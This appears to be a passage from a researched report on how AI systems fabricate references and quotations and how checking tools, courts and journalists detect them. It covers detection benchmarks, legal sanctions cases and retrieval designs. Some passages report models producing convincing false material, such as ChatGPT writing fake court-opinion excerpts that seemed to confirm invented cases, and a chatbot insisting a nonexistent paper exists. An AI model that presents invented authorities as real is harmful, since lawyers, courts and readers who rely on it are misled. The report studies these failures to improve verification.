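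The models were worst at catching references that were nearly right. A typical model caught about half of the references in which the team had swapped in another paper's authors, and about two-thirds of those with one or two words changed in the title. It caught at least 81% of every other main type, including invented titles credited to a real paper's authors and working DOIs with a false title and authors. A model has to recall the right author list to detect a wrong one, and author lists are the part models reproduce least accurately when they write references.

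Most of these faults are artificial, so Kim and colleagues also used 341 ChatGPT-generated references to journal articles, checked by hand, from Walters and Wilder's 2023 study. They tested four of the models on these references, as well as bibtex-updater, a database-matching program written by one of the team.

| Checker | Invented works caught (139) | Real titles with wrong authors caught (12) | Genuine references flagged (172) |
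|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 18% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 25% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35% | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 92% | 86% |
| bibtex-updater | 100% | 25% | 8% |

Checkers that found nearly every invented work missed most of the false authors on real titles. The difference is large, but the middle column covers only 12 references. Qwen3-235B is an exception only because it flagged almost everything. The database program has the same weakness for a different reason, because it finds the real paper by its title and then seldom flags the names.

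Every checker also caught a smaller share of GPT-4's errors than of GPT-3.5's. The detection rate fell from 99% to 84% for bibtex-updater and from 94% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4 invented fewer works and more often gave a real paper the wrong authors. If newer models continue in this direction, a larger share of the remaining fabrications will be the kind that tools catch least often.

When a model checks references without a database, its verdicts also depend partly on how familiar it is with the papers. GPT-5.1 flagged 76% of the genuine references to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which were too recent to be in its training text, compared with 41% for papers from 2021 to 2023. Most of the other models also did much worse on the newer papers, though the two Claude models' results hardly changed.

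When GPT-5.1 could make up to five database lookups per reference, it caught 97% of the faulty references, up from 84% without lookups, but it also flagged 48% of the genuine ones, up from 41%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. When Kim and colleagues ran bibtex-updater first and passed only the undecided references to a model, they caught 99% of the faulty references and flagged 4% of the genuine ones. They treat these figures as an upper limit on performance because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the test.

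If familiarity influences the verdict, a famous name could make a model more likely to accept an invented reference, as it might a human reader. No published experiment seems to have tested whether an invented authority, such as a false attribution to a leading scholar or a made-up institute, raises a model's rating of a reference.

The closest comparison in Kim and colleagues' data comes from Qwen3-VL-235B, one of the twelve models, which caught 92% of the invented titles attached to a real paper's authors and 97% of the wholly invented references. Chance could easily produce that difference with this many references, and the two groups had different titles. A proper test would give a model the same invented title three times, once with a famous author in the field, once with an obscure one and once with an invented one.

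### Which fabrications each kind of tool catches

The table below combines these test results with what the matching rules imply. Its entries for tools that search databases apply when the tool extracts the reference correctly and the databases contain no invented works.

| Kind of tool | Invented title, real author | Real title, wrong authors | Title a word or two off, right authors | Hijacked identifier, invented title |
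|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier lookup only | Misses, unless the identifier is dead | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Title matching, as in HalluCiteChecker | Catches | Misses | Often misses | Catches through the title |
| Weighted score, as in AtomGPT's tool | Usually catches | "Partial" if all are wrong, misses if some are right | Misses | Usually catches through the title |
| Separate comparison of titles and authors, as in Hallucinator | Catches | Catches, with false alarms | Depends on the threshold | Catches |
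| Language model without lookups | Usually catches | Catches about half | Catches about two-thirds | Usually catches |

A real detail protects a fabricated citation from checking tools mainly when that detail is the title. Most tools start by searching for the title, so a real author's name does little to protect an invented paper. A working identifier also does little, unless the tool stops checking once the identifier leads somewhere. If the title is real, the citation passes the search, and only a strict comparison of authors can then expose false names. That comparison also causes many of the tools' false alarms.

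Citation-checking tools leave some useful clues unused. Denny and colleagues found a reference with a real title and venue but four wrong authors. It gave a starting page of 974, but no paper in those proceedings begins on that page. None of the five tools Badalova and Mayr tested lists page numbers among the details it compares.

Real details in a fabricated reference can also make a flag harder for a person to settle. Stringhini and Blackburn used Hallucinator to screen submissions to two conferences whose reviewing they organised, and found hallucinated references in 19 of about 700 papers. One reference was to an invented paper attributed to another organiser of the same conference. Its title was so close to that of one of the organiser's real papers that the organiser had to check their own publication record to be sure they had not written it.

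None of the five tools opens the cited work to check its contents, so an invented quotation attributed to a real paper would pass them all. The dissertation method includes this check for a sample of citations, but its pilot study did not test that step.

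## Invented quotations and court cases

The best-documented examples of invented quotations come from court filings. When a lawyer quotes words that no judge wrote, the other side has a reason to check the quotation, and a judge who finds an error often explains it in a public decision.

### What a legal citation contains

An American legal citation begins with the name of the case. For the best-known case about invented decisions, that name is *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, and the rest of the citation is 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, 461 (S.D.N.Y. 2023). "F. Supp. 3d" is the third series of the Federal Supplement, which prints decisions of federal trial courts. Lawyers call such a set of volumes a reporter.

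| Element | In the example | What a checker can test with it |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Mata and Avianca | Existence: is there a case with this name? |
| Volume, reporter and first page | 678 F. Supp. 3d 443 | Existence: does a decision begin there? Match: is it this one? |
| Court and year | Southern District of New York, 2023 | Match: did this court decide this case in that year? |
| Page of the passage | 461 | Support: are the quoted words there? |

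The volume and page in a case citation work much like a DOI, since they lead to one printed decision. Courts also give each case a docket number when someone files it.

Write P(w) for "decision w has these parties", R(w) for "w is at this place in the reporter" and C(w) for "w comes from this court and year". A quotation adds two more conditions: Q(w), that w contains the quoted words, and S(w), that w supports the point for which the lawyer cites it. The lawyer has used the source correctly only if

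∃w [P(w) ∧ R(w) ∧ C(w) ∧ Q(w) ∧ S(w)]

An existence check tests whether the party names or the reporter citation belong to a real case. A match check tests whether the party names, reporter citation and court all belong to the same decision. Neither check covers the quotation or the statement the case is cited to support, so an invented quotation with a correct citation passes both. Someone has to open the decision to find the error.

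### An invented case with a real docket number

Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca over an injury, and in March 2023 his lawyers cited several decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Avianca's lawyers could not find them and told the court in their reply two weeks later. Judge P. Kevin Castel then asked the Eleventh Circuit's clerk about one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

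The clerk's answer appears in Castel's *Order to Show Cause* (2023). No case before the court had involved a party named Varghese since at least 2010, and the docket number on the supposed opinion belonged to a case brought by a man named George Cornea. The reporter citation, 925 F.3d 1339, also belonged to another case. It is a page in the middle of *J.D. v. Azar*, which a different appeals court decided. Searching for the case name or checking it against either number would have exposed the fabrication.

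When the court demanded copies of the decisions, Mata's lawyers filed excerpts from all but one. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, they described the excerpts as what an "online database" had made available. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of rulings on AI fabrications, that ChatGPT had written the excerpts too. Anyone who checked the brief against them could have found its false claims confirmed. Castel called the legal analysis in the Varghese text "gibberish". The text also cited other cases that do not exist and real ones that do not support its points.

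### Invented quotations in real cases

The fabrications in *Mata* were easier to detect because the cases were missing from every legal database. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California employment appeal, most of the cited cases were real, but 21 of the 23 quotations in the opening brief were invented. *AI sanctions reach CA* (2025), a post on an appellate law blog, reproduces the court's summary: the quoted words did not appear in the cited cases "or anywhere else", many of the cases did not discuss the topics for which the lawyer cited them, and a few did not exist.

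An existence check would have caught only those few. For the others, the lawyer had the right parties, court, year and page, and only a search of each decision's text would have revealed the problem. He told the court that he had used ChatGPT to improve his drafts and then checked the result for errors with other AI programs. He argued that he had not known AI could invent legal authority. The court fined him $10,000. According to TDCAA (2025), a Texas prosecutors' association, the court replied that lawyers have a fundamental duty to read the authorities they cite.

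The judges in *Noland* found the invented quotations themselves. They declined to make the lawyer pay the other side's costs because the other side had not reported the problem and seemed to have learned of it only from the court. The opposing lawyers had good reason to look for weaknesses in the brief, but they missed nearly two dozen false quotations.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight faulty uses of legal authority in a motion by a company called IBSpot.com. Some of the cited decisions did not support the point, some came from the wrong jurisdiction, and some of the quotations were inaccurate. The court waited for the opponent's response before acting, and the opponent pointed out only one problem, a quotation that did not exist in the cited opinion. The opponent may have noticed more and thought one was enough, so the difference is only weak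 evidence of how much a reader with a stake in finding errors overlooks.

Other courts have since dealt with the same kind of fabrication. In *Shayan v. Shakib* (2025), a different division of the California court found that one brief contained many invented quotations attributed to published decisions. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for a reply brief with quotations and assertions that the cited cases did not support.

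### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Fabricated quotations from judges also appear outside court. In July 2025 an Australian government department published a review of its welfare compliance system, for which it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000. The review cited a nonexistent book under the name of Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the same university, noticed the citation. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field.

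The report also contained an invented quotation attributed to a judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a real case about automated welfare debts. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, which disclosed that the firm had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay part of its fee.

A library search would have exposed the book, but checking the quotation required a search of the court record. Rudge caught the false reference despite Crawford's name because he knew enough about her work to find the title implausible. An invented book in her own field might have gone unnoticed for longer. Participants in experiments on the Moses illusion also noticed wrong names that did not suit the story. An anchor can therefore expose a fabrication when a reader knows the person and the invention doesn't fit.

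KPMG, another large consulting firm, had a problem similar to Deloitte's, as Hale (2026) describes in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*.

### How to check a quotation

Checking a quotation from a court decision takes six steps:

1. Find the decision from its citation, and confirm that the parties, court and year belong to the decision at that place in the reporter.
2. Obtain the full text from the court or an independent database.
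3. Put the quotation and the decision into the same form. Remove line breaks, page numbers and hyphens at the ends of lines, and treat straight and curly quotation marks alike.
4. Divide the quotation wherever it has an ellipsis, which marks omitted words, or square brackets, which mark changed ones. Search for the pieces.
5. Read the surrounding passage to see whose words they are. A judge may be repeating a party's argument in order to reject it, or the words may come from a dissent.
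6. Decide whether the decision supports the point.

The second step matters because in *Mata* the same chatbot produced both the citation and the text of the opinion. Langham (2026) describes a law firm that adopted a stricter rule after its court filings contained AI errors. The responsible lawyer must now download and review a PDF of the opinion behind every quotation.

For the fourth step, suppose that the quotation divides into pieces q₁ to qₙ, and that each piece begins at position pᵢ in the decision. The quotation passes if the search finds every piece and

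p₁ < p₂ < … < pₙ

so that the pieces occur in the order in which the lawyer gives them. Lawyers often quote a line from *Mata* as "[a] fake opinion is not 'existing law'". The brackets show that the original has a capital A. A program that searches for the bracket as well would find nothing and raise a false alarm, but the rest of the sentence is on page 461, where the citation places it.

Scanned documents cause further false alarms. In one online copy of Castel's order, the text behind the page image has "fumished by plaintif's counsel" where the judge wrote "furnished by plaintiff's counsel", so an exact search for the correct words fails. A program can allow for a few wrong characters, but then it may also accept "now" in place of "not".

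An ellipsis can do the same damage even when the remaining words are genuine. In *An v. Archblock* (2025), a Delaware judge wrote, "The use of GenAI in legal work is not inherently problematic." A dishonest or careless writer could replace "not" with an ellipsis. The text on either side would still match the decision and be in the right order, so the quotation would pass the fourth step while reversing the judge's meaning. Only the fifth and sixth steps would catch it.

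If a quotation is missing from the cited decision, a wider search can show whether it comes from somewhere else. Will's letter opinion in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc.* (2025) concerns a motion by a man representing himself. According to Skadden's *Robo-Counsel* (2025), the court searched for his quotations in Westlaw, a large commercial database, and found them in no federal or state case. Lawyers credited real sentences to the wrong case long before chatbots, but a sentence that appears in no decision is much harder to explain as that kind of mistake.

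### A correction that left the false law in place

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a 2026 dispute about legal fees in the same Delaware court, shows why the last step can't be left out. Will's order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026) sets out the sequence:

- On January 22 the plaintiffs filed a brief. Five days later the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in it.
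- On January 28 the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had revised the brief with an AI tool and had not verified the citations. He filed a corrected version.
- The defendants replied that the correction had removed quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases.
- On January 29 the lawyer insisted that the cited authorities "are real" and that they supported his arguments. He also complained that the defendants had gone to the court without discussing the errors with him first.

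Will's example is *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real Delaware decision from 2002. The corrected brief still cited it for the principle that people who manage a company nearly always have a personal financial stake aligned with it. *Perconti* concerns someone's use of company money for personal benefit and contains no such idea.

If the sentence had quotation marks in the first version, as Will's account implies, the checks would have turned out as follows:

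| Check | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Does *Perconti* exist? | Passes | Passes |
| Do the parties, court and year match? | Passes | Passes |
| Are the quoted words in the decision? | Fails | Nothing to search for |
| Does the decision support the point? | Fails | Fails |

The correction removed the only fault that a simple text search could detect, but left the one that could be found only by reading. The lawyer argued that the authorities were real, which was true of *Perconti* but addressed only the first row of the table.

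Will ordered him to explain why he had removed the quotation marks but kept the propositions, and to say whether he had personally read the decisions before filing the correction. She later ordered him to pay $2,500, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). The lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not recheck the citations after their review. More than 200 of the firm's employees had completed AI ethics training, and its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. Will accepted these measures as a reason not to sanction the firm as well.

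Several people could have checked this brief, and a policy required one of them to. Brinsa does not say whether the junior lawyer and the paralegal opened the cited decisions or only confirmed that the citations led to real ones, a check that *Perconti* would have passed.

An Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, was similar but involved invented cases instead of quotations. A party deleted the fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law those cases had supposedly established. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that the court ruled this was not a correction and called it a coverup.

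### Counting the cases that courts have caught

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started his database in April 2025 because he could find little data on how often hallucinations reach the courts. It had grown to 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on AI-generated falsehoods, and he makes a few exceptions where nobody confirmed the use of AI.

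Each entry records what kind of material was false. The main categories for court decisions correspond closely to the three checks. An existence check catches "fabricated case law", but someone has to open the source to catch "false quotes" and "misrepresented case law". Other labels cover invented or misrepresented exhibits. One filing can contain several kinds of error, and the entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

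Vaquill downloaded the data on October 12, when the database had 2,184 cases, and counted the American entries:

| American entries | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, 2023 | 4 |
| Lawyers, 2024 | 14 |
| Lawyers, 2025 | 207 |
| Lawyers, 2026 to October | 361 |
| Lawyers, with a professional sanction | 116 |

Many entries in the database record only a warning or a demand for an explanation, so an entry does not necessarily mean that someone was punished. The database also contains little information about which AI tools produce the errors, since 466 of the 587 entries for lawyers list the tool as implied or unidentified.

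The number of cases seems to have fallen during 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools.

Part of the decline is probably due to a delay in finding cases. Between October 10 and November 23 the database grew by 150, but it contained only 117 decisions from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must date from before October. The figures for recent quarters will probably keep rising. Even so, 117 cases in about eight weeks is roughly 200 a quarter, and late additions would have to more than double that number to reach 462.

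A second possibility is that the errors have become harder to notice. If newer models invent fewer cases but still misquote real ones, fewer filings will fail the quick check that opponents and judges are most likely to make. The database can't distinguish this from a real improvement, because a case enters it only after somebody notices the error and a court writes about it. Counting the categories by quarter would help a little, since a rising share of false quotations and misrepresentations would suggest that the mix of errors is changing. It wouldn't show how many errors go undetected.

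Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered", and he may be right, but his data can't confirm it. According to his page, the database doesn't track the wider universe of false citations. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contain unchallenged errors. The false quotations in *Noland* would have gone unchallenged too if the judges had relied on the opposing lawyers to find them.

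### Tools for checking legal citations

The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs a free tool called Citation Lookup, which finds the decision that a legal citation refers to. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that it handles one citation at a time. A version for programmers checks all the citations in a document against more than 18 million in the organisation's records and flags those it can't find.

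Hicks says the tool tests only whether a case exists. She recommends careful reading to catch real cases that don't support the point, and a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, to catch decisions that have been overturned. Her list of mistakes doesn't separately include invented quotations from real cases, which were most of the problem in *Noland*. A program could catch many of these by searching the decision's text, which the Free Law Project already has for the cases it publishes.

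Charlotin has built his own checker, PelAIkan, which grew out of the database, and offers sample reports and a demonstration. Both descriptions come from the tools' makers, and Hicks gives no detection or false-alarm rate. A lawyer therefore can't use these descriptions to compare the tools with each other or with the scholarly checkers.

Independent researchers have tested legal research tools that use AI to answer questions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates measure errors in the tools' own answers, not how well a program detects errors in somebody else's brief.

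A test of legal checkers would have to include genuine citations with small errors, because courts make mistakes too. Will's order in *Leiske*, which is about false citations, gives the date of her own letter opinion in *An v. Archblock* as April 5, 2025, but the letter is dated April 4. A checker that required an exact date match would flag this genuine citation.

The test would also need invented cases whose names already appear in real documents. Anyone who searches for "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" today will find it in *Mata* and in many later discussions of that ruling. Legal databases have had to decide how to represent such cases, which is the subject of the UNC library's article. Mixon (2026), in *Citation Laundering*, describes a more serious version, in which a fake case gains legitimacy by appearing in real legal documents. His example is a California dog custody dispute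 that ended with $5,000 in sanctions. A name search is therefore reliable only if it leads to the decision itself, rather than to a document that mentions it.

### Quotations in the news

A court decision has a fixed text, so a careful search can prove that a quotation from it is false. Journalists mostly quote people, and no complete record exists of what a person has said.

Some fabricated news quotations fail much simpler checks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation, found several in 2025. The technology site WinBuzzer quoted EFF staff members Corynne McSherry and Eva Galperin and linked to articles that neither had written. The links did not work, so anyone who clicked on them would have had reason to doubt the quotations. The site's editor admitted that the quotations were false and blamed the AI tools he used for research, which he said seemed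 to invent quotations for the EFF in particular. That would fit the idea that a familiar name makes a model answer instead of declining, but it is one editor's impression.

Other sites invented people and linked them to the EFF. In 2026 the EFF found that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts within two months. After the EFF contacted the site, it published an article quoting an executive director who doesn't exist either. The EFF could not establish whether AI had produced these articles.

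A reader can catch an invented spokesperson by looking for the name among the organisation's staff, but a false quotation from a real employee passes that check. McSherry and Galperin, however, could recognise that the words were not theirs. When the expert is invented, there is nobody to do this, so discovery depends on someone at the organisation seeing the article.

A byline can be false as well. CJR's *When the Pink Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* describes an article containing invented quotes attributed to Emily Bell, who directs the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The article was credited to John M. Anderson, supposedly a former Washington Post and Politico journalist. A journalist called John Anderson did work for both, but he has no connection with the site that published the article. A search for Bell or Anderson would have turned up a real person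 with the right career.

The clearest case of invented words attributed to real people involves Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC. He wrote about a Tow Center publication on the future of journalism and quoted eight people. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance journalist, could not find the quotations anywhere. He then examined Vandermeersch's newsletter and found fabricated quotations in 15 of its 53 posts. Vandermeersch said he had summarised reports with AI tools and worked from the summaries, trusting that they were accurate. His employer, the publisher Mediahuis, suspended him.

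The people he quoted were real and worked in the field he was writing about, so checking their names and jobs would have found nothing wrong. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) is by one of the eight, who cohosts a podcast on the same subject and could plausibly have said something similar. When the author spent some time searching for the remark, Google's AI summary pointed to somebody else's speech, which quoted the author on a different matter. Even the author, who had supposedly made the remark, could say only that they had never said it as far as they could tell.

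## What changes when models and checkers can search

Many chatbots now search before they answer. In a method called retrieval, software looks for documents that match the question and adds them to the model's input, so the model has real titles and authors to copy.

### How retrieval prevents invented references

A model can miscopy a title or add another paper from memory even when its input contains real papers. Academic search tools such as Elicit, Consensus and Undermind therefore seem to generate references with ordinary code instead of the model. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes one such design in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (2025).

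1. The database gives every record a unique label, such as R1.
2. The search returns the records that best fit the question, and the model writes an answer that cites them by label only.
3. A program checks that each label belongs to one of those records. If a label doesn't, the model has to write the answer again.
4. The program replaces each label with the title, authors, venue and identifier from the database.

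The model never writes the reference, so it can't invent one, and the fields belong together because they all come from the same record. In the earlier notation, if the record is accurate, a single work w satisfies T(w), A(w), V(w) and D(w), which is the condition a chimeric reference fails.

The program in step 3 checks only the labels. It stops the model from citing a paper that doesn't exist, or a real one that the search did not return. But the model can still misdescribe a paper, attach the label R1 to something it took from R2, or write a sentence from memory with no citation.

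This design also needs a fixed collection of records, which a chatbot that searches the open web doesn't have. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that these chatbots' answers mix claims from cited pages, uncited search results, and the model's memory.

### Tests of tools that search

In 2026 Tay tested 100 references, 50 from Consensus and 50 from Undermind. He used a service that looks up each identifier and compares the registered title, first author, year and journal with the reference. The service matched 93 references, 14 of them with small errors such as a wrong year. It flagged the other seven as suspicious, but all seven were real works. Some had no DOI, some appeared under the title of a different version, and one title, "Cite Unseen", had been shortened to "Unseen".

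Tay calls this a small, informal test. Even with no invented references among 100, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. But the result is expected given the design, and two 2024 studies that Tay cites also found essentially no invented references in academic search tools. The seven false alarms came from faults in the database records, which the model could not have prevented.

Tools that search the open web do worse. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* examined ten commercial systems, mostly from 2025. Eight were chatbots with search, and two were deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. The systems gave about 23,000 web addresses in answer to 100 research questions.

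A program requested each web address. If the page did not load, the program checked the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. It counted the address as a dead link if the archive had a saved copy and as invented if it did not. The share of invented addresses ranged from 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13% for Google's research agent.

The study concludes that research agents invent more addresses than chatbots with search, 10.7% compared with 4.8%. However, nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses came from Google's agent. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight chatbots, so the difference may be due more to Google's agent than to research agents in general.

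The method can also err in both directions. The team describes its rates as lower bounds, but a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as invented, which makes the rates too high. An address that leads to an unrelated page counts as sound, so the test misses hijacked identifiers completely.

The same team then gave three models a small program for checking links and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of broken links in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its links were still broken at the end.

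These results leave out the 10% to 20% of links that the program could not classify, often because of paywalls or websites that block automated visits. When the team opened 600 such links in a real browser, 11% were dead, which would add one or two broken links per 100 overall. Checking links also does not lead a model to better sources, since any page that loads will pass.

Access to search does not always reduce fabrication. Xu and colleagues repeated their test of 13 models with search and step-by-step reasoning switched on, and the average share of invented titles rose from 53% to 55%. For GPT-5 it rose from 43% to 59%. But the team reached the models through another company's interface, which may not have given the models the same search tools as the developers' own products.

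### Invented papers and wrong details

Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, counted invented papers separately from real papers with wrong details. Researchers described eight current projects. Students then asked three mid-2025 systems with online search for up to 50 relevant papers per project. The team checked the 641 references that the researchers had not found themselves, and later repeated one project with a newer model.

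| System | References | All details correct | Real paper, wrong details | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 196 | 46 | 149 | 1 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 139 | 108 | 31 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 306 | 57 | 228 | 21 |
| All three | 641 | 211 | 408 | 22 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5, one project | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Only 3% of the references from the three older systems were invented, but 64% had at least one wrong detail. The first author was wrong most often, in 306 of the 399 references that the team could compare field by field. The title was wrong in 181, the journal in 124 and the year in 105. Models also get author names wrong most often when they write references from memory.

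The 3% figure is probably too low. The team began with the DOI or link, and if it led to any paper, they counted the reference as a real paper with wrong details. An invented title with a real paper's DOI would therefore not count as invented. In 54 references, the title, first author, year and journal were all wrong. Some of these may be real papers with the wrong DOI, but if all were invented, the share would rise to 12%.

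ChatGPT Pro 5.5, which the team tested in July 2026, made no errors in 40 references. With so few references from a single project, its true error rate could still be around 7%, but even that would be far below ChatGPT-4o's, which got details wrong in three out of four references. Hell and colleagues think better use of search tools is the likely reason.

### How to check whether a source supports a claim

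As invented works become rarer, more of the remaining errors will involve real works that don't say what the model cites them for. The way search tools choose papers can contribute to this. Many of them turn texts into lists of numbers and compare the lists by the cosine of the angle between them, as Niimi did with references:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity score for two texts is the same whichever comes first. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that support has a direction, because a paper can prove a claim without the claim proving anything about the paper. A high score mostly means the two texts are about the same subject. If the claim is that coffee disturbs sleep, a study that found no such effect could score as highly as one that did.

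To find out whether a source supports a claim, a person or program has to read it. An automated support check usually works like this:

1. Find each sentence with a citation, and the sources that go with it.
2. Split the sentence into separate factual statements.
3. Retrieve the text of the sources and look for relevant passages.
4. Decide whether the passages support each statement.

*Dr.Credit* (2026), which describes a way of training research agents, includes instructions of this kind for a language model. One example is the claim that "A launched in 2024 and raised $10 million". A source that mentions only the launch supports half of the claim, and adding a second source for the money supports all of it.

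Suppose that a claim consists of statements p₁ to pₙ and cites sources s₁ to sₖ. The sources cover the claim between them if

∀i ∃j (sⱼ supports pᵢ)

so that every statement has some source. A checker that compares each source with the full sentence applies a stricter test:

∃j ∀i (sⱼ supports pᵢ)

where one source has to support everything. The strict test rejects the example with two sources, which is a false alarm.

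The looser test has the same weakness as checking a reference one part at a time. One study might show that a drug lowers blood pressure in mice, and another that it is safe for people. A model could then cite both for the claim that the drug safely lowers blood pressure in people. If the checker splits that claim into "lowers blood pressure" and "is safe for people", it will find a source for each part, even though neither study tested the whole claim.

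Paywalls cause a more basic problem, because a program cannot compare a claim with an article it cannot open. In a second test, the team that studied web addresses found that between 7% and 17% of the links from each of three models blocked automated access. Most of these links led to academic publishers and similar sites, so the sources that scholarly claims depend on are the hardest for support checks to open.

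Programs make errors when they read only part of a long document. One recent study used a limit of 5,000 characters to test whether pages were relevant. That covers little more than the abstract and introduction of a typical paper, so a result reported later would seem to be missing.

When a source only partly supports a claim, a checker has to decide whether to count the claim as supported. SemanticCite, a tool that Tay mentions, sorts claims into supported, partially supported, unsupported and uncertain. According to the study of web addresses, it classifies 84% of citations correctly, but it needs access to the cited work.

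### How often the sources support the claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent measurements in *Cited but Not Verified*. They had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations, drawing on a set of 130 research questions. A program extracted each sentence with its links, retrieved the pages and tested whether each link worked. A language model judged whether each page was about the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in it. The table shows six of the models.

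| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A reader who clicks one of these links will nearly always find a real page about the right subject, but for most of the models, the page fails to support the sentence that cites it roughly half the time.

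Citations from two models became less reliable when the models were allowed to search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic, so a check of links and topics would have missed the decline.

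But the scoring is strict. A citation fails if the page contradicts the sentence or doesn't mention the facts, or if the judge is uncertain. The program also counts a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may not have been for all of them. And it tests each link separately, so two sources that each support half of a sentence both fail. Reports based on more searches may contain more such sentences, which could explain part of the decline.

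Other tests give higher figures. DeepResearch Bench, which supplied some of the questions, has its own measure of citation accuracy, and the study of web addresses reports scores of 78% to 94% on it. The tests evaluated different systems, but the gap is wide enough that the scoring rules probably matter too.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for where an AI research system loses the connection between a claim and its source. Such a system often has one agent that summarises web pages, another that combines the summaries, and an orchestrator that writes the final report. For 20 research questions and three open-source systems, the team sampled up to ten sentences per agent per question and compared each sentence with the material that the agent had received.

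Agents that handled one document at a time made errors in 1% to 15% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made errors in 62%. This fits Onweller and colleagues' finding that support declines as the number of searches rises.

In AI-Q's final reports, 85% of the errors arose at the orchestrator. Only about 31% of these were statements that its input did not fully support. In the rest, the input supported the statement, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the supporting note had no citation of its own. A failed support check therefore doesn't show that a claim is false or that the model made it up, because the system may have read a good source and then cited a different one.

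These verdicts are also uncertain. Hirsch and colleagues had people classify 50 sentences, and their program agreed with the final human verdict on 76%. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62 between the program and the people. It was only slightly higher between two people, at 0.71, so some of the disagreement comes from sentences that are hard for anyone to classify.

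A support check also doesn't test whether the source is reliable. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no test that covers the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source. If a source cites an invented paper, a search may turn up more apparent evidence that the paper exists.

### When a search confirms an invention

Tay traced a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar, where its entry was marked "[CITATION]". Its supposed authors, Williamson and Piattoeva, are real scholars who published on related topics in 2019 and 2020.

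Such entries are a by-product of how Google Scholar counts citations. It collects scholarly works, extracts their bibliographies, and tries to match each reference to a work it already has. When it finds no match, it can create an entry from the reference alone. Tay thinks it probably does this only after several works have cited the same paper. The new entry then collects citations, although nobody has seen the paper.

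Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-5.2 Instant with web search, to find the nonexistent paper. It answered that the paper existed and cited a page on another journal's website that referenced the same paper. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake because it found a social media post about the problem, but its answer changed with the wording of the question.

An existence check is supposed to establish

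∃w T(w)

that is, that some work has this title. Finding the title in a bibliography establishes only

∃p M(p)

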